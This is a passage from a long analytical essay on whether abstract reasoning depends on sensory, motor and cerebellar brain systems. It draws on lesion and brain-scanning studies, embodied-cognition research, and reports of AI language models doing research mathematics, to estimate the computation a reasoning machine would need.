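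A task closer to reasoning gives similar results. People decide whether a picture of a rotated hand shows a left or a right hand. As *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains, they take longer if the position would be awkward for their own hand, which suggests that they imagine moving it. People born without arms do this task about as well as other people when the pictured hand is in a simple position. In another study, however, people born with one malformed hand performed atypically on pictures with more complicated finger and wrist positions.

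None of these people is missing the motor cortex. Vannuscorps and Caramazza cite evidence that the brain areas that would have represented the missing limbs instead represent neighbouring parts of the body. When people born without arms watch hand actions, areas that control their mouths and legs become active. Their brains may also have compensated in other ways. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* found that some people born with paralysed faces recognise expressions efficiently, but says their visual systems may have become unusually good at it.

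A patient known as J.R. is a better test, because J.R. was losing brain tissue involved in movement. Over three years, a degenerative disease shrank the primary motor and premotor cortex, parts of the parietal and frontal lobes and the basal ganglia on both sides of J.R.'s brain. J.R. found it increasingly difficult to carry out actions but still recognised them as quickly and accurately as healthy people. J.R.'s adult brain had little time to reorganise, so the case is good evidence that recognising actions doesn't need a healthy motor system. It is weaker evidence about planning and scientific reasoning, which the study didn't test, and the shrunken tissue may still have partly functioned.

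### Living without a cerebellum

If people could reason normally without a cerebellum, most of the brain's neurons would be unnecessary for reasoning.

A few people are born without a cerebellum. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) describes a 24-year-old woman who went to hospital with dizziness and nausea. Scans found no trace of a cerebellum. She had first stood without help at four and walked at seven, always unsteadily, and people outside her family could not have understood much of her speech before she was six. As an adult she was married and had a daughter. Yu and colleagues rated her movement problems as moderate and her mental impairment as mild.

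Compensation by other brain regions weakens this evidence less than it weakens the evidence from blindness. Even if other regions took over the cerebellum's usual work, they did so without the missing tissue, and the argument about computing power requires only that the total be smaller. If the rest of her brain was normal in size, she had about 17 billion neurons instead of 86 billion. By weight, which is probably a better guide to computation, only about a tenth of her brain was missing.

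Her case also can't show whether a person without a cerebellum could do science, because she never went to school. That could have lowered her test results and would have kept her from learning much mathematics, whatever her ability.

In *Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2018) tested a 26-year-old woman with the same condition, apparently the same patient. They tried to teach her to blink at a signal by giving it shortly before they triggered a reflex blink. She still hadn't learned after a week of intensive training. When asked to reproduce time intervals, she made those of less than a second too long and those of several seconds too short. Her brain had compensated well enough for her to walk and talk, but apparently not well enough for her to learn the blink or reproduce the intervals accurately.

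*Small but Mighty*, an article about misunderstandings of the cerebellum, reports that in all the well-studied cases, people without a cerebellum had trouble with movement and also with thinking, such as late speech, low intelligence or poor results at school. Among children whose cerebellum is malformed but not absent, worse malformations generally come with worse problems of both kinds. Popular accounts sometimes describe people who live normally without a cerebellum, which the article calls a "neuromyth".

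That pattern suggests that the cerebellum contributes to thought, but whatever stopped the cerebellum from growing may have damaged other parts of the brain too. The patient in *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria*, for example, also had abnormal folding of the cortex on both sides. Data on living patients are scarce and inconsistent, partly because many people with the condition die young.

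The effects on the cortex can also be indirect. One patient with only part of a cerebellum moved almost normally but had severe cognitive problems. A scan showed reduced blood flow in the left frontal cortex and in the parietal and temporal cortex, and the researchers who examined the patient attributed this to disrupted connections with the cerebellum. If they were right, these areas of the cortex were present but couldn't work properly by themselves, which counts against premise 3.

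Adults who damage a normal cerebellum can have trouble reasoning. *The cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome* (Schmahmann and Sherman, 1998) examined 20 patients whose disease was confined to the cerebellum. It identified a typical set of problems that, according to *Schmahmann's syndrome*, includes poor planning, abstract reasoning and working memory, difficulty switching between tasks, and trouble with spatial thinking. Changes in behaviour were most obvious when the damage was in the posterior lobe, much of which connects with association cortex, or in the vermis, the strip down the middle.

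A scientific AI would need to plan and reason abstractly, so these patients' difficulties are a serious argument against leaving out the whole cerebellum. The patients had grown up with a cerebellum, so their difficulties can't all come from a failure to learn as children. The cerebellum apparently still contributes to thinking in adults.

But an adult who loses the cerebellum may do worse than someone born without one, because the rest of the adult's brain developed to work with it, while the other person's brain had to develop another way of working from the start. A machine designed without a cerebellum is more like the person born without one, so the mild impairment in Yu and colleagues' patient is the more relevant result. However, it rests on far fewer cases. Wu and colleagues counted only eleven living people in the medical literature who had been born with no cerebellum.

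### Reasoning with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one of the two cerebral hemispheres, usually to stop severe epilepsy in a child. The cortex on one side contains about 8 billion neurons, only 9% of the brain's total, but together with the white matter beneath it makes up about 41% of the brain's weight. The cerebellum, by contrast, contains a large share of the brain's neurons but accounts for little of its weight.

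Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, studied a middle-aged man who had this operation as an adult after a massive stroke. Six years later, they described him as high-functioning. His case is unusually informative because an adult brain is less able than a child's to move functions from one side to the other. But it is only one case, and being described as high-functioning doesn't mean that he could do research.

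Fisher and colleagues scanned him at rest and compared him with 20 healthy people. They examined seven networks, which are groups of regions in the cortex whose activity tends to rise and fall together. In his remaining hemisphere, all seven were more strongly linked to each other than in the healthy group. The stronger links may be how his brain compensated, but a scan at rest can't show what they contribute to reasoning.

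A case like this avoids the main problem with blindness, because the missing hemisphere can't contribute to the man's reasoning. But it doesn't test premise 2. Each hemisphere has its own sensory, motor and association cortex, so the surgery left him with about half of each. His case is evidence that a brain can manage with much less cortex overall, including less association cortex, but not that it can manage without the areas for seeing and moving.

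Reasoning may survive the loss of a hemisphere partly because some brain networks are duplicated. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021) note in *Reorganization of the Social Brain* that the networks for understanding other people usually include matching regions in both hemispheres. If some reasoning networks are duplicated in a similar way, a machine might need only one copy, which could at most halve the computation. The saving would be smaller if the two sides normally share the work, and a person with one hemisphere might then think more slowly or do badly on harder problems.

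Low average test scores after such operations don't show how much the missing tissue mattered, because children who need them have often had years of seizures, and the disease behind the seizures may have affected the other hemisphere as well. A very good score from even one person would be more informative, since it would prove that one hemisphere can be enough to perform at that level.

### Damage that does impair reasoning

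If premise 2 is true, damage to a fairly small set of brain regions should harm reasoning much more than damage elsewhere. Psychologists usually test this by measuring fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned facts. A typical task is to choose the shape that completes a pattern.

When healthy people work on such problems in a scanner, certain regions of the frontal and parietal lobes become active. Many other difficult tasks activate the same regions, so researchers call them the multiple-demand network. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* cites research by Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues, who found that damage within these regions was selectively associated with poor fluid reasoning. Patients who had lost more of the network tended to score lower.

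This is the best evidence from brain injury for premise 2. If reasoning drew equally on the whole brain, the effect of an injury would depend on the amount of damage and not its location. Brain activity seen in a scanner could be a side effect of thinking, but a patient who reasons worse after losing a region has probably lost something that contributed to reasoning.

Patients with major frontal damage also show what psychologists call goal neglect, in which they can understand and repeat the rules of a task but then fail to follow them. This bears on planning because the patients have trouble using what they know to control what they do next.

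However, the effects on reasoning scores can be modest. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, patients with frontal damage scored 0.46 standard deviations below healthy people on a test of fluid intelligence. That is about 7 points on an IQ scale, so the average patient would still outscore roughly a third of healthy people. The gap was much larger, at 1.3 standard deviations, for verbal fluency, which involves producing as many suitable words as possible in a limited time.

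People might still reason much worse if they lost the whole network. The study compared patients with damage on the left to patients with damage on the right, and a patient with damage on one side still has the matching regions on the other. Frontal injuries also vary in size and often miss parts of the network.

Studies of brain injury have linked poor reasoning to different regions. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* reviews earlier work, much of it on soldiers with penetrating head wounds. Some studies linked poor test scores to damage in the left temporal and parietal lobes, others to damage at the very front of the left frontal lobe, and several to damage in the white matter that connects distant regions. Some of the tests weren't good measures of fluid intelligence, and a head wound can tear nerve fibres far from where the object entered.

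Cutting a bundle of white matter fibres can ruin someone's reasoning, even though the fibres mainly carry signals between brain regions. A drop in scores after an injury therefore shows that reasoning depended on whatever the injury destroyed, but not how much computation happened there.

The network also lies on both sides of the boundary in premise 2. One of its main parts runs along the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe, and Van Essen counted much of the cortex there as visual. A designer who removed everything with a visual function might therefore also remove part of what people use to solve abstract problems.

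Premise 3 is harder to test on people. Patients with damage to the network show that reasoning needs it, but they can't show whether it is enough on its own. Everyone who reasons after losing sight, movement, a cerebellum or a hemisphere still has much of the cortex for perception and movement, and no injury removes all of that cortex while leaving the rest intact.

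## Is abstract thought built out of sensory and motor processes?

Theories of embodied cognition hold that thinking depends on the body and on the brain's sensory and motor processes. If the stronger versions are right, a designer can't remove the processes for seeing and moving and keep the reasoning intact, because some of the reasoning happens in those processes. Studies of brain injury have not settled whether these versions are right.

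People who hold these views disagree about how closely thought depends on perception and movement. Some think only that children must see and handle things to learn to think. Others think reasoning shares circuits with perception, or even that people partly re-run perception whenever they think. Narayanan's doubt that abstract reasoning is a separate skill could rest on any of these claims, but they have very different consequences for how much computing power a reasoning machine would need.

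### Concepts made from stored perceptions

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou sets out the boldest view in detail in *Perceptual symbol systems* (1999). In his account, when someone looks at a chair, sensory areas of the brain respond, attention picks out part of the response, such as the chair's shape, and association areas store a record of it. When the person later thinks about chairs with none in sight, the association areas use that record to reactivate some of the original sensory activity. Records of the same feature build up into what Barsalou calls a simulator, which can produce endless variations. People also have simulators for movements, such as lifting, and for inner states, such as hunger. He thinks abstract concepts are complicated combinations of physical and inner events.

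Barsalou's theory doesn't require any of this to be conscious. He chose as an epigraph Bertrand Russell's remark that abstract work leaves scholars much worse than average at picturing things. On his theory, those scholars could still be reactivating sensory areas without noticing any images.

Most cognitive scientists of the time assumed instead that the brain translates perceptions into a separate internal code. The symbols in such a code are *amodal*, meaning they don't resemble any perception, just as the word "chair" doesn't look like a chair. The argument about computing power depends on such a code being possible, at least in machines, because a reasoner with its own code can work without any visual machinery.

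Barsalou objected that there was little direct evidence for amodal symbols in the brain, and that nobody had explained how the brain would translate perceptions into them or connect them back to things in the world. He also cited patients in whom damage to the visual system had disrupted knowledge of things people recognise mainly by sight, such as birds.

The objections about translation are weaker when applied to machines. Barsalou himself pointed out that many artificial neural networks develop arbitrary codes. Their training starts from random connection strengths, so two networks can end up representing the same input quite differently. He also acknowledged that amodal systems can handle propositions and combine symbols freely, which science requires, though he thought they represented space and time clumsily.

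In their 2000 book *Where Mathematics Comes From*, the linguist George Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez argued that people understand mathematical ideas through metaphors taken from bodily experience. In their account, for instance, people think of addition as putting objects into a pile and of a set as a container.

Some mathematicians and physicists describe their own thinking in sensory and motor terms. *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development* (Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene, 2018) quotes a letter in which Albert Einstein called the elements of his thought "visual and muscular". It also cites experiments on algebra in which the imagined movement of terms in an equation interacted with real motion.

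But an idea's origin doesn't determine how much work it takes to use. Someone can say that prices have risen without picturing anything going up. The metaphors may show how people first learned mathematics but little about what a mathematician's brain does during a proof.

### Do people re-run an action to understand a sentence?

If people understand a sentence about an action by partly re-running the action, the sentence should affect their own movements. Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak tested this in 2002 with sentences such as "Art handed you the pen" and "You handed the pen to Art". People moved a hand toward or away from themselves to press a button showing that the sentence made sense. In the first experiment, 35 people responded an average of 155 milliseconds faster, about 9% of the average response time, when their hand moved in the same direction as the action in the sentence.

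This became one of the best-known results in the field, but it did not hold up in a much larger test. In *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021) ran a version of the experiment in 18 laboratories with 1,278 people. The team, which also included Glenberg, decided in advance to treat any effect below 50 milliseconds as negligible. Native English speakers took an average of 1,935 milliseconds to start moving whether or not the directions matched, and no laboratory found a reliable effect.

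Some embodiment researchers think the average hides differences between people. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* reports that people in almost every laboratory fell into two clusters, one faster when the directions matched and one slower. It also describes the procedure as complicated, since the direction of the response could change from one trial to the next. The two clusters could mean that sentences affect movement differently in different people. But a theory that predicts faster responses gets little support from slower ones unless it can specify beforehand who will be slower.

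Even if the effect is real, people might not be re-running the whole scene. *Sentence-based mental simulations* suggests that they could be reacting to the last words they read just before moving, such as "to you".

Morey and colleagues did not dismiss embodied cognition altogether, because other evidence for it doesn't depend on this test. For example, brain scans show that motor areas become active when people read words for actions. The psychologists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza have argued that this activity may be a by-product, since a reader may understand the word "kick" somewhere else in the brain before activity spreads to the areas that control the leg. A scan would show an active motor area whether or not it helped the reader understand the word.

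Damage to those areas is a better test. Patients whose surgery had damaged sensorimotor cortex could still process action verbs normally, according to *Neurosurgical lesions to sensorimotor cortex do not impair action verb processing*. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that people must mentally re-run a movement to understand the word for it, though it can't rule out a small contribution from that cortex.

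The evidence from strokes is more mixed. *Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge* describes a 47-year-old man, AA, who could no longer use objects properly, mime their use or imitate actions. He could still recognise objects, name them and judge their properties as well as healthy people could, so he didn't need to be able to use a tool to know what it was. However, his knowledge of actions was moderately to severely impaired, as one would expect if concepts of actions depend on the systems for performing them. Another possible explanation is that the stroke damaged two separate systems.

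*On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends* states the basic proposal of embodied cognition as that people use sensory and motor systems "to some extent" when they think about concepts. Defenders of embodied cognition often make a modest claim like this one, rather than claiming that every thought re-runs perception. The paper contrasts this with a proposal by Anna Leshinskaya and Caramazza, in which one part of the brain stores the fact that bananas are yellow and can use it without help from the areas that process colour. The two parts interact only when the task requires it.

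All these experiments used words for physical things and actions, which should be the words people are most likely to understand by re-running sensory and motor processes. If people can understand "kick" without the motor cortex, they are less likely to need it to understand "prime number".

### New skills in old circuits

A second group of critics appeals to the reuse of brain areas and makes no claim about mental simulation. In *Neural reuse* (2010), Michael Anderson starts from the observation that evolving a new use for an existing part is often easier than evolving a new part. He quotes Darwin, who compared this to building a machine from old wheels, springs and pulleys. Anderson hypothesises that a brain area performs a basic operation that many abilities can use, and that it often keeps its original function when it takes on another. Broca's area, for instance, known for its role in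 language, is also active when people prepare a movement, recognise an action or imagine a person moving.

Anderson reviewed 1,469 brain-scanning experiments in eleven fields, including vision, action, language, mathematics and reasoning. A typical region of the cortex was active in experiments from nine of the eleven fields. The pattern was the same when he divided the cortex into nearly 1,000 small regions. In most of the experiments, researchers had subtracted the activity recorded during a comparison task, which should have removed most of the activity caused by steps common to both tasks, such as looking at a screen or pressing a button.

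Premise 2 would be doubtful if nearly every region helped with reasoning, but the figure of nine out of eleven fields is weaker evidence of that than it seems. There were about 134 experiments per field on average. If one experiment is enough to count a field, a region active in only 2% of experiments, spread evenly, would be expected to turn up in about ten of the eleven fields. As with motor areas and action words, activity alone also doesn't show that the region was necessary.

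Anderson also predicted that older brain regions would have more uses, because there has been more time for those uses to evolve. He had no agreed list of which regions are older, so he assumed that the back of the brain is older than the front, which he admitted was an oversimplification. Regions farther back did tend to be active in more tasks, with a correlation of about 0.41. Position explains only about a sixth of the variation, but most researchers would have expected the opposite trend, because they consider the visual areas at the back the most specialised in the cortex.

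Newer abilities should also draw on more widely scattered brain regions. Language was the most scattered of the abilities Anderson compared, and reasoning was second. But the difference between reasoning and visual perception was not statistically reliable, so his data don't show that reasoning is more scattered than visual perception.

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and the neurologist Laurent Cohen proposed a similar theory, neuronal recycling, in 2007. Anderson's reuse happens mainly over the course of evolution, whereas recycling happens within one person's life. Reading and algebra are too recent for evolution to have supplied circuits for them, so each learner's brain has to repurpose circuits that evolved for something similar. As people learn to read, part of the left visual cortex becomes more responsive to letters and less responsive to faces. Dehaene (2017) proposed in a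 lecture that advanced mathematics recycles brain areas for time, number and space.

### Mathematicians in the scanner

*Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (Amalric and Dehaene, 2016) tested this by scanning the brains of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 academics from other fields. Participants listened to statements, thought about each one for four seconds, and judged whether it was true, false or meaningless. Some statements were about analysis, algebra, topology or geometry, and others were about general knowledge, such as what happened to debtors in ancient Greece. The mathematicians judged 63% of the mathematical statements correctly, while the others judged 37% correctly, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

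When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, the same regions in the prefrontal cortex, along the intraparietal sulcus, and low on the sides of the temporal lobes became active for all four branches. Difficulty doesn't explain the pattern, because easy mathematical statements activated these regions more than hard general-knowledge ones did. The same regions responded in both groups when people did simple sums or just looked at numerals. The mathematicians' results still showed this overlap after Amalric and Dehaene removed every statement with even an indirect reference to numbers.

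The intraparietal sulcus also helps guide the eyes and hands and mentally rotate objects. So advanced mathematics seems to use circuits that also serve perception and movement, much as Anderson and Dehaene would predict.

Language areas, by contrast, were active while people listened to a statement but contributed little while the mathematicians thought about it. Amalric and Dehaene also cite patients who have lost nearly all language and can still do algebra. In 2024, Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson used such evidence to argue that language is mainly a tool for communication and that people can think without it. If they are right, a mathematician may need neither sensory cortex nor some parts of association cortex. Language may still matter for learning mathematics. According to Dehaene, the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke thinks it lets people combine their separate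 systems for number and space.

There was also a hint that mathematical skill takes up brain space otherwise used for processing faces. One region on the right side of the brain responded less to faces in mathematicians than in the other academics, while a region on the left responded more to formulas. Amalric and Dehaene urge caution about the face result because they don't know whether mathematical training caused it or whether it affects how well mathematicians recognise people.

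Ideas of number and space can be abstract without being visual, and blind mathematicians help to separate the abstract from the visual. Amalric and colleagues scanned the brains of three blind mathematicians. One was born without eyes and had a doctorate on a branch of mathematical logic. The other two had lost their sight by the ages of 10 and 11. One of these two had done all his high-school mathematics in his head because the Braille notation didn't suit the lessons.

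Of the three blind mathematicians, the two who had once been able to see scored 67% and 79% on the hard statements, at least as well as sighted mathematicians. The man born without eyes scored 44%, but he also had less mathematical training. On easier statements about geometry, all three did slightly better than the sighted average. Their brains used much the same regions as those of sighted mathematicians, including the area low in the temporal lobe that responds to written numerals. Amalric and colleagues concluded that a normal brain network for advanced mathematics can develop without visual experience. The network might still need other experience, since all three men grew up touching, hearing and moving around.

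All three blind mathematicians also had extra activity in visual cortex, like the blind people Bedny studied. This might have been mental imagery, or the brain might have put idle visual cortex to a new use. The sighted mathematicians also found many of the statements easy to picture but showed no such activity, which is evidence against the imagery explanation and against the idea that mathematicians re-run early visual processing as they think. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the scans measured only how much more active a region was for mathematics than for general knowledge, so they would miss any visual processing that was equal for both.

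Children's brains seem to be organised for mathematics before school begins. Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026), in *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, repeatedly scanned children from preschool into the first years of elementary school while they listened to mathematical sentences. A network that responds to mathematics was already present at the first scans, with some specialisation for arithmetic and geometry. School refined it by raising activity in some places and lowering it in others, rather than simply adding new areas. This fits the theory that learning mathematics repurposes existing circuits for number and space. But preschoolers have already spent several years seeing and handling things, so the scans can't show whether those circuits needed that experience to develop.

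### Gut feelings and decisions

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that good decisions depend on signals from the body. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, people learn to associate options with bodily reactions, such as a tightening stomach. When they later consider a similar option, the reaction returns and discourages or encourages that choice. Planning often involves choosing between uncertain options, so a planning machine might need some counterpart to these reactions.

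Damasio developed the idea to explain patients with damage to the lower, inner part of the prefrontal cortex. They had largely normal intelligence but weak emotional reactions, and they made bad decisions. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, describe a card game that tests for the problem. A player picks 100 cards from four decks without knowing the rules or how long the game will last. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty. Over ten cards,

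the two bad decks give 10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250, and

the two good decks give 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250.

Before healthy players could explain what was wrong with the bad decks, they had begun to avoid them and to sweat slightly when about to choose from one. The patients did not sweat before choosing, and they kept returning to the bad decks. Several patients did so even after they had worked out which decks were bad.

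Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game with healthy players, questioned them in more detail, and found that most knew a good deal about the decks early on. They also suggested that the patients may instead lose because they have trouble dropping a learned preference for the bad decks, which pay more per card. Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis was about emotional signals, whether or not a player also has conscious knowledge, and that dropping a preference itself requires an emotional "stop" signal. That reply makes the two explanations hard to tell apart.

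Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence observed in *The somatic marker hypothesis* (2006) that the evidence for the hypothesis comes largely from this one game. Bechara and colleagues had already rejected that description, citing the earlier studies of patients. They also acknowledged that emotions can make people's decisions worse. On some tasks, patients with this damage make better decisions than healthy people.

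The body's role in decision-making is doubtful. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* objects to the indirect route in Damasio's theory, in which the brain evaluates an option, changes the state of the body, senses the change, and only then decides. Since the brain has already evaluated the option at the first step, it isn't obvious what changing and sensing the body adds.

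Patients with pure autonomic failure allow a direct test because the disease destroys the nerves that control automatic reactions such as sweating and heart rate. *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004) reports that these patients played the gambling game as well as healthy people and did worse only on a test of attributing emotions. People whose spinal cord is completely severed in the neck have also played the game normally.

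Damasio's theory is compatible with such results because it includes an "as-if loop", in which the brain represents a bodily reaction that the body never produces. Autonomic failure usually begins in middle age, so these patients might be relying on representations they formed when their nerves still worked. But if the brain can imitate the body's signal, a machine could presumably imitate it too.

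Carrying the signal wouldn't take much computation either, since a feeling that an option is good or bad contains only a few bits. Working out how good the option is could take a lot, but any planner has to do that. But patients with damage to the parts of the prefrontal cortex that deal with emotion and reward plan badly even when they know the facts, which suggests that a designer should be careful about leaving those parts out.

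### What each kind of dependence would cost

If people need sensory and motor experience only to develop their ability to think, a similar machine would need more computation to train but no more to run. Training it on 20 years of human experience would take about 6 × 10^23 operations, at Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for a whole brain. Its builders would have to train it only once, and could then copy it as often as they liked. They might need a large computer to train a reasoner that runs on a small one, which matters for predicting who could build such a machine and when.

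A reasoning machine would need any circuits that reasoning shares with perception and movement. Suppose that half of a brain's computation serves only perception, movement and the body, 30% serves only reasoning, and 20% serves both. The machine would then need 50% of the brain's computation. Someone who labels the shared part "sensory" would put the figure at 30% and overestimate how much can be left out. The shared 20% isn't an addition to the computation needed for reasoning, because it already does part of the reasoning.

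In the extreme case, if every region of the cortex takes part in reasoning, a designer who copied the brain would have to keep the whole cortex, which makes up 82% of the brain's weight but has only 19% of its neurons.

There are two reasons to expect a lower figure. The first is that brain scans are too coarse to show whether two tasks use the same neurons. In the study of blind mathematicians, each measurement covered a cube 1.5 millimetres across, which contains tens of thousands of neurons. Amalric and colleagues cite recordings from inside the brain which found that the temporal region for numerals has separate but intermingled sites for recognising numerals and for calculating. A region can therefore look shared on a scan even when much of it serves only one of the two tasks.

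Second, reasoning may need only a small part of what a shared circuit can do. Someone thinking about a triangle might need an operation that the visual cortex performs, but not the thousands of copies of that operation that the cortex uses to process a whole scene.

Re-running perception would add the most computation, because the machine would need sensory processing as well as whatever does the thinking. Suppose that thinking happens in the cortex without sensory or motor maps, which makes up 44% of the brain's weight, and that weight is a fair guide to computation. If each thought also reactivated all of the mapped cortex at full strength, it would need the whole cortex, or 82% of the brain's computation. If it reactivated only a tenth of the mapped cortex, it would need slightly less than half. Reactivation is partial in Barsalou's theory, so the lower figure is closer to what he had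 in mind, although nobody has measured the fraction.

The computing power needed for abstract thought also depends on how often a reasoner uses perception and how quickly it needs the result. Under Leshinskaya and Caramazza's proposal, a reasoner would use its sensory systems only for certain problems. A mathematician can take a minute to picture a surface, and a machine given as much time could do the same calculations on slower hardware. That would lower the FLOP/s it needs but not the total number of operations.

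For mathematics, at least, there is good evidence of shared circuits and little sign that people repeat early visual processing. But Amalric and Dehaene gave mathematicians only four seconds to judge statements that others had written. Someone who spends months looking for a new proof, or designing an experiment with real equipment, may rely much more on mental pictures.

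## What does reasoning learned from text show about the need for a body?

The mathematicians in the brain-scanning studies, including the man born without eyes, all grew up with bodies, whereas a language model learns without one. It is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text, and nearly all its knowledge of the world comes from what people have written. If it can do research mathematics, then at least one demanding kind of reasoning can be learned without years of seeing and handling objects.

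The leading models of late 2026 also train on images and on problems whose answers a computer can check, so they aren't pure examples of reasoning learned from text. But none of them learned to count by handling objects, and they are much closer than any human patient to being reasoners without sensorimotor experience.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The zeros of the zeta function (the inputs for which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on a single line.

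The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They checked the steps with several programs and confirmed that the proof's conclusion matched a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check in which an independently written program went through the nearly 1.5 million Lean declarations that the results depend on and found no errors.

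Imitation can't explain this result, although sceptics often argue that language models only imitate the writing of people who understand a subject. There was no finished proof to imitate, and style doesn't affect whether a proof passes a proof checker.

Alpöge also contributed a good deal, however. His announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how the two divided the work. Alpöge had a way to combine two different ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he steered the search towards the real situation that resembled it. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". One of Claude's suggestions was the length of a chain of constructions at the centre of the argument, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Much of the last stage used a branch of number theory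 in which he is not an expert. The work took about six weeks and started from a result that OpenAI had announced in early October.

The proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone, because a person chose where to look. That choice may have been the hardest step, and the person who made it had a visual cortex and a lifetime of visual experience.

An earlier result involved much less human guidance. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote programs, tested ideas against known zeros and reviewed each other's work. It proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from the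 previous best of 41.6%, but did not prove the hypothesis itself.

Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". Claude made the mathematical choices, although it relied heavily on recent papers by human mathematicians. Its main step was to combine their results with a paper from 2000. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians checked the work afterwards. Another case falls somewhere between these two. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 in July to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a problem another mathematician had suggested to him.

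Narayanan's worry about selection applies here too. If AI companies try thousands of problems and announce the ones they solve, the successes may be problems that happen to suit machines. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, pointed out that people had for decades named it as the mathematical result to watch for. A week before the proof appeared, forecasters on one prediction site still expected one around 2035.

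These results are strong evidence that a reasoner can learn mathematics without sensorimotor experience, but weaker evidence that it can do without circuits like those in the parietal lobe that mathematicians use for number and space. A network that has learned a lot of geometry may have built something that does the same job. If so, the computation needed to run the network already includes that part. The designer would still not need to supply whatever a person uses to catch a ball or recognise a face.

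### What text leaves out

Language models lack some of what people know about ordinary things. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words. "Grounding" means a word's connection to experience of the thing it refers to. The human ratings came from two existing surveys, one of 829 people and one of 3,500. Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini.

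The ratings covered 18 features of a word's meaning. Seven were non-sensorimotor, such as how exciting or calming the thing is. Six were sensory, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were about movement, such as how much they experience it through actions of the torso. People don't agree perfectly on such questions, so Xu and colleagues compared how well each model agreed with people to how well people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of features for which they found no evidence that the model agreed less well.

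| | Trained on images? | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A second analysis compared how models and people relate words to each other. Pasta, for example, should be closer to noodles than to roses, even though pasta and roses both have a strong smell. The models again resembled people most on the non-sensorimotor features. For the two OpenAI models, the resemblance was only 0.13 standard deviations weaker on sensory features, but 1.87 weaker on motor features. For the Google models, both gaps were above 2.

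The study shows that text, at least as these older models learned from it, conveys some kinds of human knowledge much better than others, and conveys knowledge about movement worst. It doesn't measure reasoning. A chemist could have unusual views about how much people experience a flower with the torso and still design good experiments. The non-sensorimotor features don't test logic either, so the models' better results on them don't show that text is enough for science.

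If images supply something that reasoning needs, training on them should make a model better at problems stated in words. Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where several of the researchers work, emphasises that the two models trained on images were more like people than the two trained on text alone. The improvement appeared in visual features and some related ones, such as touch. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its exposure to pictures, and Gemini, which was also trained on images, didn't match people on any sensory feature by the standard in the table. Comparing word ratings across four commercial products also can't show whether images improve reasoning. A fair test would be to train two models on the same text with the same compute, add images for only one of them, and give both the same written problems in mathematics or planning.

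Later work suggests that a model can close much of the gap without new images. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned the small model GPT-4o-mini, meaning they trained it further, on human sensory and motor ratings of words. The correlation between its overall arrangement of 1,572 English words and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724. A version fine-tuned only on Dutch words reached 0.577 in English, and it also improved on movement, although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses.

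That transfer would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised ratings. It seems to have already had much of the relevant information and to have learned how to use it for this task. But fine-tuning on the same kind of knowledge in question-and-answer form barely improved the ratings. GPT-4o-mini can process images, yet before fine-tuning its ratings of how visual things are had almost no correlation with people's (−0.08), which is another reason to doubt that pictures alone solve the problem.

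### Knowledge inherited from people with bodies

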